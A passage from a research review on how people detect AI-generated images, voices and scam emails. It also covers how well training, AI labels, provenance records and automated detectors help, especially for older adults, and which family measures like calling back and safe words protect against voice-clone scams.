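The lesson also removed people's bias towards answering "real", as the criterion (c) fell from about 0.3 to 0 in both groups. At those averages, ordinary participants would mistake about 51% of real faces for fakes with the lesson and 46% without it, while super-recognisers would mistake about 37% either way. Ordinary participants who took the lesson also spent nearly twice as long on each face, so some of the benefit may have come from looking more carefully.

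Geissler and colleagues compared five short lessons on AI-generated pictures, including portraits, street scenes and invented news events. They analysed answers from 1,112 American adults, who took one lesson or none and then judged 15 pictures, ten of them fake.

The written tips described five kinds of flaw: impossible anatomy, an image that looks too perfect, objects that couldn't work, wrong shadows or reflections, and implausible scenes. The picture lesson added a fake image to illustrate each one. In the game, people looked for the flaws under a time limit. The practice lesson had ten pictures with feedback and no tips, and the last lesson was a paragraph on how image generators work. Geissler and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 561 people. The d′ values in the table come from applying the usual formula to each group's averages.

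| Lesson | First study: fakes caught | First study: real accepted | First study: d′ | Repeat: fakes caught | Repeat: real accepted | Repeat: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 1.28 | 68.5% | 83.3% | 1.45 |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 1.44 | 79.8% | 77.7% | 1.59 |
| Tips with pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% | 1.49 | 81.1% | 83.1% | 1.84 |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 1.30 | 77.7% | 74.8% | 1.43 |
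| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 1.26 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 1.54 |
| How fakes are made | 64.5% | 84.0% | 1.37 | 71.8% | 80.2% | 1.43 |

Tips with pictures worked best, raising the share of fakes caught by 13 percentage points in both studies. But people who received them were also more likely to answer "fake" in general. In the first study, a better ability to tell real from fake accounts for only about 4 of the 13 points, and greater suspicion accounts for the other 9. In the repeat study, each accounts for about half.

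The game did worse on this measure. In the repeat experiment, players correctly identified 9 percentage points more of the fakes but 8.5 points fewer of the real pictures, so their d′ was no higher than that of people who had no lesson.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not generally make people more sceptical of real images, but this is less certain for the picture lesson. In the first study, the rate at which people accepted real pictures was 4 points lower among those who took this lesson, and the margin of error allows for a drop of up to 9 points. The drop became statistically reliable when the researchers included answers they had excluded because people had seen the pictures before or had trouble loading them. The repeat study showed no drop, so any loss of trust is probably small.

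Practice with feedback on ten pictures made no reliable difference to detection, perhaps because ten is too few. Players of an online listening game kept improving for about 20 rounds.

### Did training make analysts less suspicious of real images?

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues tested 32 US government analysts for *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026). The analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute talk by an expert, and then judged 40 more. The talk covered the same five kinds of flaw as Geissler and colleagues' tips. Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mainly because the share of real images that analysts correctly judged to be real rose by 14 points.

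Those two figures appear to be mistaken. The researchers divided the images into two sets, and about half of the analysts saw set A before the talk and set B after it, while the rest saw them in the opposite order. Their regression results give these averages:

| Order | Real accepted, before and after | AI images caught, before and after | All answers correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
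| Set A first | 67%, 63% | 78%, 84% | 72%, 73% |
| Set B first | 61%, 71% | 77%, 87% | 68%, 78% |
| Average change | +3 points | +8 points | +5.5 points |

One group improved by 1 point overall and the other by 10. The published 9-point figure is the difference between those improvements, and the published 14-point figure is the corresponding difference for real images. Such a difference can appear even if training has no effect. If set B were 4.5 points harder than set A, one group would appear to get 4.5 points worse and the other 4.5 points better, a difference of 9.

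Averaging the two groups cancels out the difference in difficulty and gives a gain of about 5.5 points, mostly from catching more AI images. The problem is clearest for portraits, where adding the published gain of nearly 40 points to a starting accuracy of 69% would give analysts an accuracy above 100%.

In a separate analysis, Kamali and colleagues averaged the two groups and found that d′ rose by 0.36, a reliable gain, while c moved by 0.12 towards answering "AI", which could be chance. The analysts therefore probably got better at telling the images apart, and they don't seem to have become less trusting of real ones. There was no untrained group, so practice on the first 40 images may have contributed to the gain.

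The examples in the talk may have helped preserve that trust. Seven of the 57 were real images with ordinary faults, such as damage from file compression, so analysts could learn that a fault doesn't prove an image is fake. Geissler and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training made people answer "fake" more often, probably because the training included no real images. Kamali and colleagues report that it raised the share of fakes caught by nearly 20 percentage points and lowered the share of real faces accepted as real by 5 points.

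### Training people to hear synthetic voices

Brief training has worked less well with voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 30 Mandarin speakers aged 20 to 32 judge 297 sentences while electrodes recorded their brain activity. One third of the sentences came from three human speakers and the rest from two kinds of voice clone, one a closer imitation than the other. The listeners then heard about 12 minutes of stories labelled "human" or "AI" and judged 297 new sentences.

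Sensitivity to the difference between human and AI speech went from 0.38 to 0.54, not a reliable gain. For the better clones, it went from 0.27 to 0.34. Listeners answered "AI" much more often after the training, perhaps because two thirds of the labelled stories were AI-generated and listeners expected the same proportion among the sentences.

Brain responses to the three kinds of speech did not differ reliably before the training. Afterwards they differed at about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds. Yang and colleagues conclude that the brain adapts quickly to subtle differences that listeners can't yet use. That may be right, but no comparison group did the task without training, so hearing hundreds of sentences could have had the same effect.

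The experiment also doesn't rule out that better voice training could work. The sample was small, and the listeners only heard the labelled stories, whereas trainees in the Southampton lesson guessed and learned from their mistakes.

### A scam-email lesson for younger and older adults

The best comparison of younger and older learners concerns scam emails. *Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026) tested 106 students aged 18 to 34 and 108 people aged 54 to 81 (average age 70). Each person judged 24 emails, half of them scams, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. After a lesson or a control task, they did the same with 24 new emails.

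One group read about common signs of a scam: a wrong sender address, misspellings, urgency, and requests to click a link or give sensitive information. A second group read the same list, typed the signs from memory, and then had to click on two signs in each of three scam emails. The control group had no lesson and only rated how personally relevant those three emails were.

| Group | Scams caught, before and after | Genuine emails accepted, before and after | Average confidence, before and after |
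|---|---|---|---|
| Older, no lesson | 71%, 68% | 62%, 60% | 7.4, 7.5 |
| Older, reading | 73%, 80% | 59%, 50% | 7.2, 7.6 |
| Older, interactive | 70%, 77% | 56%, 45% | 7.7, 7.9 |
| Younger, no lesson | 69%, 65% | 67%, 67% | 6.7, 6.6 |
| Younger, reading | 75%, 79% | 61%, 58% | 6.4, 7.0 |
| Younger, interactive | 69%, 85% | 62%, 48% | 6.8, 7.4 |

Neither lesson improved sensitivity in either age group. Both made people more inclined to answer "scam", with the criterion falling from −0.19 to −0.40 after reading and from −0.16 to −0.52 after the interactive lesson. The size of this shift did not differ reliably by age.

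Alberts and colleagues suggest that the extra caution may protect people. Suppose an older person receives 1,000 emails, 50 of them scams. At the rates in the table, the interactive lesson would help that person catch three or four more scams, but would also make them doubt roughly 105 more genuine emails. The lesson could still be worthwhile if checking a genuine email takes a minute and a scam would cost thousands of dollars. It would be harmful if the person ignored a real warning from a bank or a message from a doctor.

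Both lessons made people more confident overall, but neither made them better at telling scams from genuine emails. Across the whole experiment, older adults were more confident than younger ones, averaging 7.6 compared with 6.8, and slightly less accurate. People who wrongly believe that a lesson has taught them to recognise scams may be less likely to check with someone else.

The list of signs is also becoming dated, since a scammer can use a language model to remove misspellings. The emails came from the researchers' own inboxes, an earlier study and websites with examples of phishing, so the experiment does not show how well people would spot phishing emails written by AI.

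### What is known about older learners

Vrijdag (2026) designed a game for older people in a master's thesis at Leiden University, *AI Education Through Serious Games*. Thirty Dutch speakers aged 60 to 85 learned five tips based on the same kinds of flaw, then judged 20 pictures and videos of people or animals, half of them AI-generated. Players found out which answers were wrong only at the end.

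The 30 players got 61% right on average, and 21 of them made most of their mistakes with animals. Nearly all found the game fun and the tips helpful, and they were more confident afterwards that they could recognise AI-generated media. Vrijdag did not test them before the game, so they might have scored 61% without the tips. Given the results of the email experiment, their higher confidence is weak evidence that they learned anything.

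The game reached people whom most online studies miss. Vrijdag recruited through personal contacts and a community centre, tested 27 of the 30 participants in person, and included 14 people who had never used an AI tool. Vrijdag also describes a ten-lesson course that taught 12 people aged 56 to 75 to use AI creatively. Their general AI literacy improved, but making pictures with AI is a different skill from recognising AI-generated pictures.

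Earlier media-literacy teaching dealt mainly with false news. Geissler and colleagues cite one such programme as evidence that teaching tailored to older adults can help them judge what is true. General tips may help some of them less. Kamali and colleagues describe an evaluation in which Facebook's "Tips to Spot False News" improved Americans' judgement by 26.5% at first. The effect didn't last, and the tips did not help people who made little use of social media, a group that probably includes many of the oldest adults.

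Few of the experiments on AI-generated media provide evidence about people over 65. Yang and colleagues' oldest listener was 32, and ordinary participants in the StyleGAN3 experiment had to be 60 or younger. Geissler and colleagues had 194 participants aged 55 or over, about 32 in each lesson or control group, and even fewer were over 65.

Vrijdag's game is the only one of these projects designed for older people, and it can't show whether they improved. A better study would randomly assign several hundred people over 65 to a lesson or a control task and test them on both real and AI-generated items.

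### How long does training last?

The Southampton experiments provide the best evidence that the effects of training can last, as participants still performed above chance after 20 days. Geissler and colleagues found a weaker effect after two weeks. In their first study, people who took the picture lesson caught 68.4% of the fakes and those with no lesson caught 63.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the repeat, the figures were 77.5% and 68.9%, and the difference was reliable. About 40% to 70% of the original advantage remained, though these are rough estimates because about a quarter to a third of participants did not return.

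The analysts, the voice listeners and the people who judged scam emails all took their final test in the same session as the lesson. A refresher every few weeks might maintain the benefit, but each one could also make people more suspicious.

### Does training work on the next generator?

Teaching people to spot a flaw works only while generators still produce it. Vrijdag notes that extra fingers are already less common in pictures from newer systems. Someone who has learned to count fingers may take a normal hand as proof that a picture is real.

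Dawel and colleagues argue that general impressions should stay useful longer than specific flaws. Generated faces still tend towards the average, according to Scientific American. Better rendering would correct a misshapen ear without necessarily making the face more distinctive.

This advice is plausible for faces of invented people, but it is easy to get around. Someone creating a fake dating profile could ask for a face with a crooked nose, or generate a hundred faces and choose the most memorable. The advice would also be of little use against a deepfake of a real person, because a good copy has that person's distinctive features. The Southampton advice to suspect polished images could lead people to doubt a professional photograph of a real person.

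Most of these experiments don't test whether skill carries over to a new generator. The Southampton team trained and tested people with StyleGAN2 faces, and the StyleGAN3 experiment also used one system throughout. The analysts' talk and test both used images from diffusion models, including Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Removing the five images that appeared in both did not weaken the result, so the analysts had learned more than how to recognise particular pictures. This doesn't show that they could recognise images from a later system.

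Researchers could directly test whether training carries over to new generators by training people on images from one generator and, a year later, comparing them with untrained people on images from a new one. If the trained group were still better at telling real images from fake ones, they would have learned something general about AI-generated images. If they only answered "fake" more often, they would still be more suspicious but no longer more accurate. Skill with images may not help with other media either, and Geissler and colleagues warn that it could give people false confidence about audio and video.

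## Do labels, provenance records and automated detectors help?

AI labels make people somewhat less likely to believe a fake picture, but they also reduce belief in true stories and do little to make a message less persuasive. The best AI models now recognise AI-generated portraits better than people of any age, so people in their sixties have the most to gain from using one. But some models wrongly flag many real photographs as AI-generated, and older people may be less willing to accept a detector's result.

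### How a provenance record works

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that shows the file's origin and editing history. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies.

When someone takes a photograph with a camera that supports the standard, the camera writes a record with details such as the device and the time. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and signs the record with a secret key. If the photographer later crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a signed entry describing the change. An AI image generator can sign its pictures in the same way, with an entry that names the tool.

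To check the record, a website or app recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the file. It then uses a public key to confirm the signature and a certificate to find out who holds the matching secret key. If someone has changed the picture without adding an entry, the check fails.

A valid provenance record proves who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the caption is true. Someone could photograph a fake on a screen, or post a genuine picture of an old flood as if it had happened yesterday.

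Provenance records are also easy to lose. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) point out in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that a screenshot doesn't keep the record, and that platforms that don't support the standard may strip it from shared files.

### Watermarks and visible labels

An invisible watermark is a pattern that an image generator hides in a picture by making tiny changes to the pixels. Software can later check for the pattern. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot, although heavy editing may destroy it. The software recognises only the watermarks it was built for, so it can't rule out that another generator made the picture.

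An AI label is a visible notice, such as "AI-generated" in the corner of a post. A platform may add one because the uploader ticked a box, the file has a provenance record, or the platform's own tool made the picture.

| Tool | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Who signed the file, and whether it has changed since | A screenshot or an upload can remove it |
| Invisible watermark | That a particular generator probably made the picture | Editing can damage it, and many fakes never had one |
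| AI label | That a person or a platform marked the item as AI | Uploaders can leave it off, and platforms can label real photographs by mistake |

A missing label doesn't prove that a picture is real. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-generated and the platform labels 60 of those. Of the 940 unlabelled pictures, 40 are AI-generated. That is about 4%, compared with 10% of the whole feed, so a missing label is some evidence that a picture is real. But people who want to deceive will avoid labels, so the 40 will probably include most of the harmful fakes.

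A missing provenance record is just as uninformative, since most genuine photographs don't have one either.

### What platforms and laws require

According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn require users to disclose realistic AI-generated content that could mislead people. Platforms usually label the output of their own AI tools automatically. Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn have adopted the C2PA provenance standard, and YouTube shows a "Captured with a camera" notice when a provenance record confirms that a video is authentic.

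These policies don't show what share of AI-generated posts gets a label. They mostly depend on uploaders being honest, and fraudsters won't be. Automatic labels can also be wrong. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had appeared on their own images.

The European Union's AI Act requires labels on publicly available AI-generated media, particularly deepfakes. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan's *Implied Authenticity Effect?* gives August 2026 as the planned start date, but the EU amended the Act in July 2026, so that date may not apply to every system.

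California's AI Transparency Act applies to AI providers with more than one million monthly users. According to *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), these providers must let users add a visible label to AI-generated images, audio and video, and must embed a hidden one themselves. A 2025 amendment moved the law's start date to August 2026 and gave large platforms until 2027 to begin showing provenance data.

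China has required visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content since September 2025. Its rules penalise removing a label or labelling human work as AI-generated.

### Do people notice labels and believe them?

People can easily overlook or forget a label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 UK adults a news article with either a press photograph or a matching AI image, which was sometimes labelled. Participants were poor at remembering where the picture had come from, and their demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed. Many people in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' discussion groups had not noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them.

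When people notice a label, they usually believe it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a short argument for a policy, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Among those told that an AI had written it, 94.6% believed this.

In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels also reduced belief in the claims that AI-generated images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A drop of 0.25 would move a typical viewer from the middle of the group to about the 40th percentile. Labels reduced people's stated intention to share the post by less, 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations.

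A label's wording may affect how well it works. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes evidence that labels stating only that AI made something have little effect on whether people intend to engage with it, while labels that warn of possible deception do more to discourage sharing. But when Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading", the two reduced belief about equally.

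### Do labels make a message less persuasive?

A label can change what people think about a message's origin without changing how the message affects them. Gallegos and colleagues asked people how much they supported a policy before and after reading an argument about it. Support rose by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. The rise was about the same whether the argument was labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled.

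Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found a similar pattern among 3,861 British adults who read an article about a universal basic income. A label naming ChatGPT as the author lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale but didn't change support for the policy. The drop was about a third as large among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so labels may have less effect as people get used to the technology.

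These messages contained honest arguments, so people had no particular reason to change their minds because of a label. A fake confession is a better test, because a viewer who knows it is fake should ignore it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. A specific warning that the video was fake weakened its influence but didn't remove it. Even viewers who said they believed the warning were more likely to think the person was guilty.

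*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* likewise reports that a warning had a larger effect on how fake a video seemed than on how reliable people thought its information was. A fake can therefore still influence people even when a label helps them recognise it.

### Do unlabelled fakes become more convincing?

If people expect a platform to label AI content, they may trust unlabelled posts more. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this with 877 German Instagram users, who judged whether the events in 12 posts had really happened. Six of the posts had AI-generated or AI-altered images, and participants in the label groups saw labels on three of those six.

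A label lowered belief in an AI image by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, while belief in unlabelled posts rose by 0.019. The rise was 0.024 for authentic pictures and 0.011 for unlabelled fakes, but only the figure for authentic pictures was statistically reliable. The extra trust may therefore have gone mostly to authentic pictures.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many fakes a platform must label to do more good than harm. If both effects stayed the same size, labelling one fake in nine would roughly break even, because a drop of 0.09 for the labelled fake would cancel out a rise of 0.011 for each of the other eight. If labels were that rare, people would probably trust unlabelled posts less, so the break-even point may be lower.

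Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a different side effect. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU and asked whether each post's claim was true. Half of the true claims and half of the false ones had AI-generated images. Some participants saw no labels, some saw accurate labels, and the rest saw a mix of accurate and inaccurate ones.

People correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims when the AI image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But in the groups with labels, people were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. They seem to have used the label to judge whether the claim was true. Overall, they were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with labels (sensitivity, d′, of 0.41) than without (0.47), a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

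Telling users that a missing label doesn't mean a post is true may not help much. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), an earlier study of credibility warnings found that unmarked posts still gained credibility after participants had learned how the warnings worked.

### Do labels help older people more or less?

There is hardly any evidence on how the effects of labels, provenance records and detectors vary with age. Pawelczyk and colleagues had only four participants aged 65 or older, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues had only 45. Wang and colleagues had a representative sample, but their main analysis doesn't give results by age.

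Pawelczyk and colleagues found that belief in AI images rose by about 0.002 for each year of age, after adjusting for internet skills. Over 40 years, that adds up to 0.08, almost as much as a label reduces belief. If the trend continued into old age, a 70-year-old who saw a label would believe a fake about as much as a 30-year-old who didn't. But the average participant was 31, so this comparison extends the trend a long way.

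Gallegos and colleagues report that older people reacted more negatively than younger people to a message with an AI label, relative to the same message with a human expert's name. This doesn't show that adding an AI label to an unlabelled message would protect older people more than younger people.

### A "verified" label on speech

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, tested a "verified source" label on audio recordings. Forty-seven Americans listened to 20 clips and marked any parts that sounded artificial. Each clip, genuine or not, had a 50% chance of appearing with the notice "This originates from a verified source".

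Listeners marked only 8% of the speech in fully synthetic clips, compared with 4% in authentic ones. The notice had no reliable effect on detection, but it was assigned at random, so it couldn't have helped anyone tell real from fake. The result therefore doesn't show that provenance labels are useless for speech.

The experiment is more useful as a test of whether false reassurance makes listeners less careful. Listeners marked about 3 percentage points more of the synthetic speech when there was no notice. That difference could be due to chance, but it could also be as large as 7 points given the margin of error. The effect might also be stronger outside the laboratory, where nobody has asked people to look for fakes. Phone calls have no visible label, so such labels are relevant mainly to recordings posted online.

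### AI models that judge pictures

Kim and colleagues gave the portraits from the online game to 19 AI models that can read both pictures and text. They showed each model the four practice portraits with the answers, then asked it to judge the other 198 one at a time. In the game, people in their twenties had averaged 88.5% and people in their sixties 65.9%. None of the 14 models tested in June 2026 was clearly better than the people in their twenties. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%.

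Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI-generated portraits but also mislabelled 15 of the 66 real photographs as AI-generated, a false-alarm rate of 22.7%. Other models did much worse. Claude Opus 4.8 mislabelled 68% of the real photographs, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick identified only 9% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits. Someone who checks a picture with whichever chatbot they already have may therefore get poor advice.

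The models' answers were also unstable. When Kim and colleagues ran the test six times with different practice portraits, the average model's answer changed at least once for about a quarter of the pictures. Some of these changes were random and would have occurred even with identical instructions.

The models' explanations were no more reliable. Many models' explanations cited overly smooth skin, both for fakes they correctly identified and for real photographs they wrongly classified as fake.

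The models might score lower on other pictures. The portraits had been online since August 2025, so some models may have been trained on them, and the fakes came from only two generators. Kim and colleagues note that dedicated detection software also tends to do worse on pictures from new generators and on edited pictures.

### Who would gain most, and at what cost?

A detector's benefit depends on how accurate its user would be without it and on how common fakes are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 portraits are AI-generated. The table is based on the experiment's accuracy rates and the assumption that people are equally accurate on real and fake portraits, which was roughly true in the game.

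| Judge | Fakes caught, out of 50 | Real photographs flagged, out of 950 | Share of flagged pictures that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in their sixties | 33 | 324 | 9% |
| People in their twenties | 44 | 109 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 14 | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 | 216 | 19% |

People in their sixties would do better with either model, catching more fakes and mistaking fewer real photographs for fakes. For people in their twenties, Claude Fable 5 would catch six more fakes but roughly double the false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol would catch no more fakes than they do but would avoid most of their false alarms. However, its low false-alarm rate is based on one mistake in 66 photographs. The true rate could be as high as 8%, which would mean nearly 80 false alarms.

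The gain also depends on when people use the detector. If people in their sixties checked only the portraits they already suspected, GPT-5.6 Sol would confirm about 29 of the 33 fakes they had noticed, but the 17 they had missed would go unchecked. False alarms would fall from 324 to about 5. These estimates assume that the model's mistakes are unrelated to people's mistakes. A detector that people have to open themselves would therefore mainly reduce false alarms, while one that ran automatically on every picture could also catch fakes that people miss.

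### Do people follow a detector's verdict?

Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, showed 292 adults in the United Kingdom, a quarter of them aged 60 or over, a mix of AI-generated and other images typical of online disinformation. After seeing each image for ten seconds, participants judged whether AI had made it and rated their confidence. They then saw the result from a commercial detector, Hive Moderation, and could change their answer.

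People changed their answers more often when they were unsure, and less often the older they were. The odds of changing an answer fell by about 1% with each year of age, or roughly a third over 40 years. This may make a detector less useful to the people who need it most.

The result is hard to interpret because the analysis included answers that already agreed with the detector, which people had no reason to change. Older people might have changed fewer answers because more of their answers were already right. That seems unlikely for the AI-generated images, since age didn't reliably predict how people judged them. Farooq and de Vreese don't report the same comparison for the other images.

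The same problem affects the finding that people relied on the detector more for realistic images. Participants had recognised only 54% of the realistic AI images, compared with 67% of the less realistic ones, so they had more mistakes to correct in the realistic set.

The researchers told participants that such tools can be wrong, but chose this detector because it classified every image in the study correctly. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would notice a wrong result. If older people are also less willing to follow a wrong result, their reluctance could sometimes protect them.

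### Voice detectors make more mistakes with older speakers

Automated voice detectors can be much better than people at spotting fakes, as Müller and Choong's detector was in the listening game. But they seem to be less reliable when the speaker is old. Researchers often measure detectors by their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags.

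*Bridging the Age Gap* (Phukan, Girish and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing detectors of AI-generated speech. The better one had an equal error rate of 12.9% on younger English speakers, 25.8% on English speakers aged 60 and over, and 28.3% on Mandarin speakers aged 75 to 85. Older voices tend to be breathier and less steady in pitch, and most training data come from younger adults.

The English recordings of older people came from only two speakers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The fakes were also unusual because each had the same words and voice as a real recording. Phukan and colleagues made them by compressing the real recordings and rebuilding them with the kind of software many AI speech systems use. A clone that says something new might be easier or harder to detect.

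In *SCDF*, Staněk, Srna and colleagues (2025) tested five detectors on real and cloned speech from 50 speakers at the European Parliament. The average equal error rate was 11.3% for speakers aged 20 to 39 and 15.8% for those aged 70 and over. Four of the five detectors did worst with the oldest group.

Better training data may solve much of the problem. Phukan and colleagues trained a new detector on older people's speech and reduced the equal error rate to 1.7%, although they tested it on recordings from the same two collections they used for training.

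These results concern the age of the speaker, not the listener. A scammer who imitates a grandchild clones a young voice, the kind detectors handle best. Their weakness on older voices matters more when a criminal imitates an older customer to deceive a bank, or when a detector wrongly flags an older person's real voice.

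## What protects a person during a voice-clone call?

Hanging up and ringing the relative on a saved number is probably the best protection against a voice clone, because it works however good the clone is. Listening for flaws is much weaker protection. If one distressed call in 100 were a clone, only about 2% of the calls a typical listener suspected would actually be clones. Officials recommend several defences that don't depend on recognising a fake voice, but there is little evidence for most of them, and the best field data concern financial abuse in general.

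### Why listening harder is a weak defence

In the 2026 round of the listening game, Müller and Choong's players caught 71.2% of the fake clips and wrongly suspected 35.9% of the real ones. If people with the same rates received 10,000 distressed calls, of which 100 were clones, they would suspect about 71 of the clones and about 3,554 of the 9,900 genuine calls. Only about 2% of those 3,625 suspicions would be right.

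| Share of calls that are clones | Chance of a clone if the voice seems fake | Chance of a clone if the voice seems real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 1 in 2 | 66% | 31% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Clones may be rare among distressed calls but common among those in which the caller demands money and secrecy. If half of such calls were clones, someone who heard nothing wrong would still have a 31% chance of talking to one. The caller's demands are therefore a better reason to check than the sound of the voice.

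Recordings of strangers only roughly approximate a call from a relative. Lavan and colleagues point out that people who know a voice well may notice flaws that strangers miss. But the game's players could replay each clip, which a frightened parent can't do.

Voice clips that use scam scripts may be even harder to judge. The 22 participants in *Can You Tell It's AI?* had a sensitivity of about zero, meaning they could barely tell AI voices from human ones. Those with some prior phishing education misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips.

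A convincing voice can even lead someone to drop a correct suspicion. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, describes a finance worker in Hong Kong who suspected a phishing attempt. The worker then joined a video call where everyone else was a deepfake that looked and sounded like a colleague, dropped the suspicion and paid out about $25.6 million.

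### What older people expect to do

LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held six focus groups with 37 adults aged 65 and over from one independent living facility in the north-eastern United States. The paper's methods section gives their ages as 70 to 94. The researchers explained how deepfake scams work, then asked participants how they would protect themselves.

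Some participants doubted that cloned voices were good enough to fool them, while one said "You really can't tell" and worried about making a mistake. Most of their strategies relied on family rather than the sound of the voice. They would ignore unknown callers, contact a relative directly, or ask for something only the family knew.

Participants had often worked out these habits with younger relatives. One constantly followed a grandson's advice that anyone with something important to say would leave a message. But ignoring unknown numbers had also made participants miss important information, such as urgent medical notifications.

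LaRubbio and colleagues argue that this help was useful because it came before any scam call. They suggest that schools teach young people to agree on a code word with older relatives, and that social media campaigns show them how to start the conversation. Grandchildren also have a reason to take part, since a scammer may use their voices. These are only proposals, and focus groups can't show what participants would do in a real emergency.

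### Hanging up and calling back

A person who hangs up and calls back on a number they trust doesn't have to judge whether the voice was real. Scammers can make a trusted number appear on the victim's screen, but this doesn't redirect a call that the victim places to that number. *Testimony of Paul Benda* (2026) cites two banks at which 40% of the calls that seemed to come from the bank's own numbers were spoofed. Calling back is therefore useful even when the right name appears on the screen.

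The American Bankers Association, for which Benda was speaking, advises people to pause, hang up, and call a number they already have. Huffman (2026) gives much the same advice in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*. This guidance is sensible, but it isn't evidence of how many frightened people would follow it.

A parent who believes that hanging up could get a child killed may well stay on the line, as Deborah Del Mastro did for more than five hours. The scam ended when she rang her daughter. Families could agree in advance that someone who isn't on the call will use another phone to ring the relative who is supposedly in danger. A person who lives alone may have nobody at home to do this, but a neighbour might be able to help.

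The relative may also not answer. LaRubbio and colleagues' participants raised this problem. In a fake kidnapping, an unanswered phone could seem to confirm the story. A list of two or three other people to ring, such as a flatmate or an employer, would make this less likely. Keeping a written list beside the phone would also help someone with memory problems, if they remember to use it.

### Safe words and family questions

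A safe word is a secret that relatives agree on in advance. A scammer who has cloned a voice from a public video can say anything in that voice but doesn't know the word. Benda recommends one that is hard to guess and nobody has posted online. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* claims that a safe word can stop AI scams "in their tracks".

There is little evidence that a family code word protects people during a voice-clone call. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes mock scam calls with 14 people, in seven pairs of relatives or friends. Participants found the calls highly persuasive because they used a cloned familiar voice and appeared to come from that person's number. Afterwards, they saw family code words as the only immediate defence. Their opinion is useful because they had just experienced such a call, but the experiment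 didn't test whether a code word would have protected them.

The victim has to think to ask for the family's code word, which is hardest when the call is convincing. A person with memory problems may forget the word or that the family has one. In a fake kidnapping like Del Mastro's, the victim may have no chance to ask the familiar voice for the word.

A real relative may forget the code word too, especially after an accident, so a family could treat a missing word as a reason to call back rather than as proof of fraud. The person who answers should wait for the caller to say the word, since saying it first would reveal it to a scammer.

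Asking the caller a question about the family needs no preparation. A participant in LaRubbio and colleagues' study received a call from a supposed grandson and asked his name. When he acted surprised that she didn't know it, she said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up.

Asking the caller about an old family event may suit some people with memory problems better than a new password, because they often remember such events more clearly than recent ones. They still have to judge whether the answer is right. A question about a pet's name or a recent holiday is a poor choice if a relative has posted about it, and Benda warns that scammers also collect details from obituaries and data breaches.

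### Trusted contacts

A trusted contact is someone a customer names in advance, whom a bank or investment firm may call if a payment looks suspicious. Unlike the customer, the contact hasn't been listening to the scammer. If the contact is the daughter the scammer claims to have kidnapped, the call can end the scam by showing that she is safe.

Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022) provide some of the best field evidence in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*. They studied a 2016 model law that lets financial professionals call trusted contacts and halt suspicious withdrawals. States adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare places with and without the law.

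In an earlier version of their paper, Carlin and colleagues estimate that the laws reduced elder financial abuse by 0.3 cases per county per month by the second year and by 0.6 by the fourth. These reductions are modest compared with the usual variation in case numbers, at 7% and 15% of a standard deviation. In the later version, they report a stronger effect on high-value crimes and where older people were isolated.

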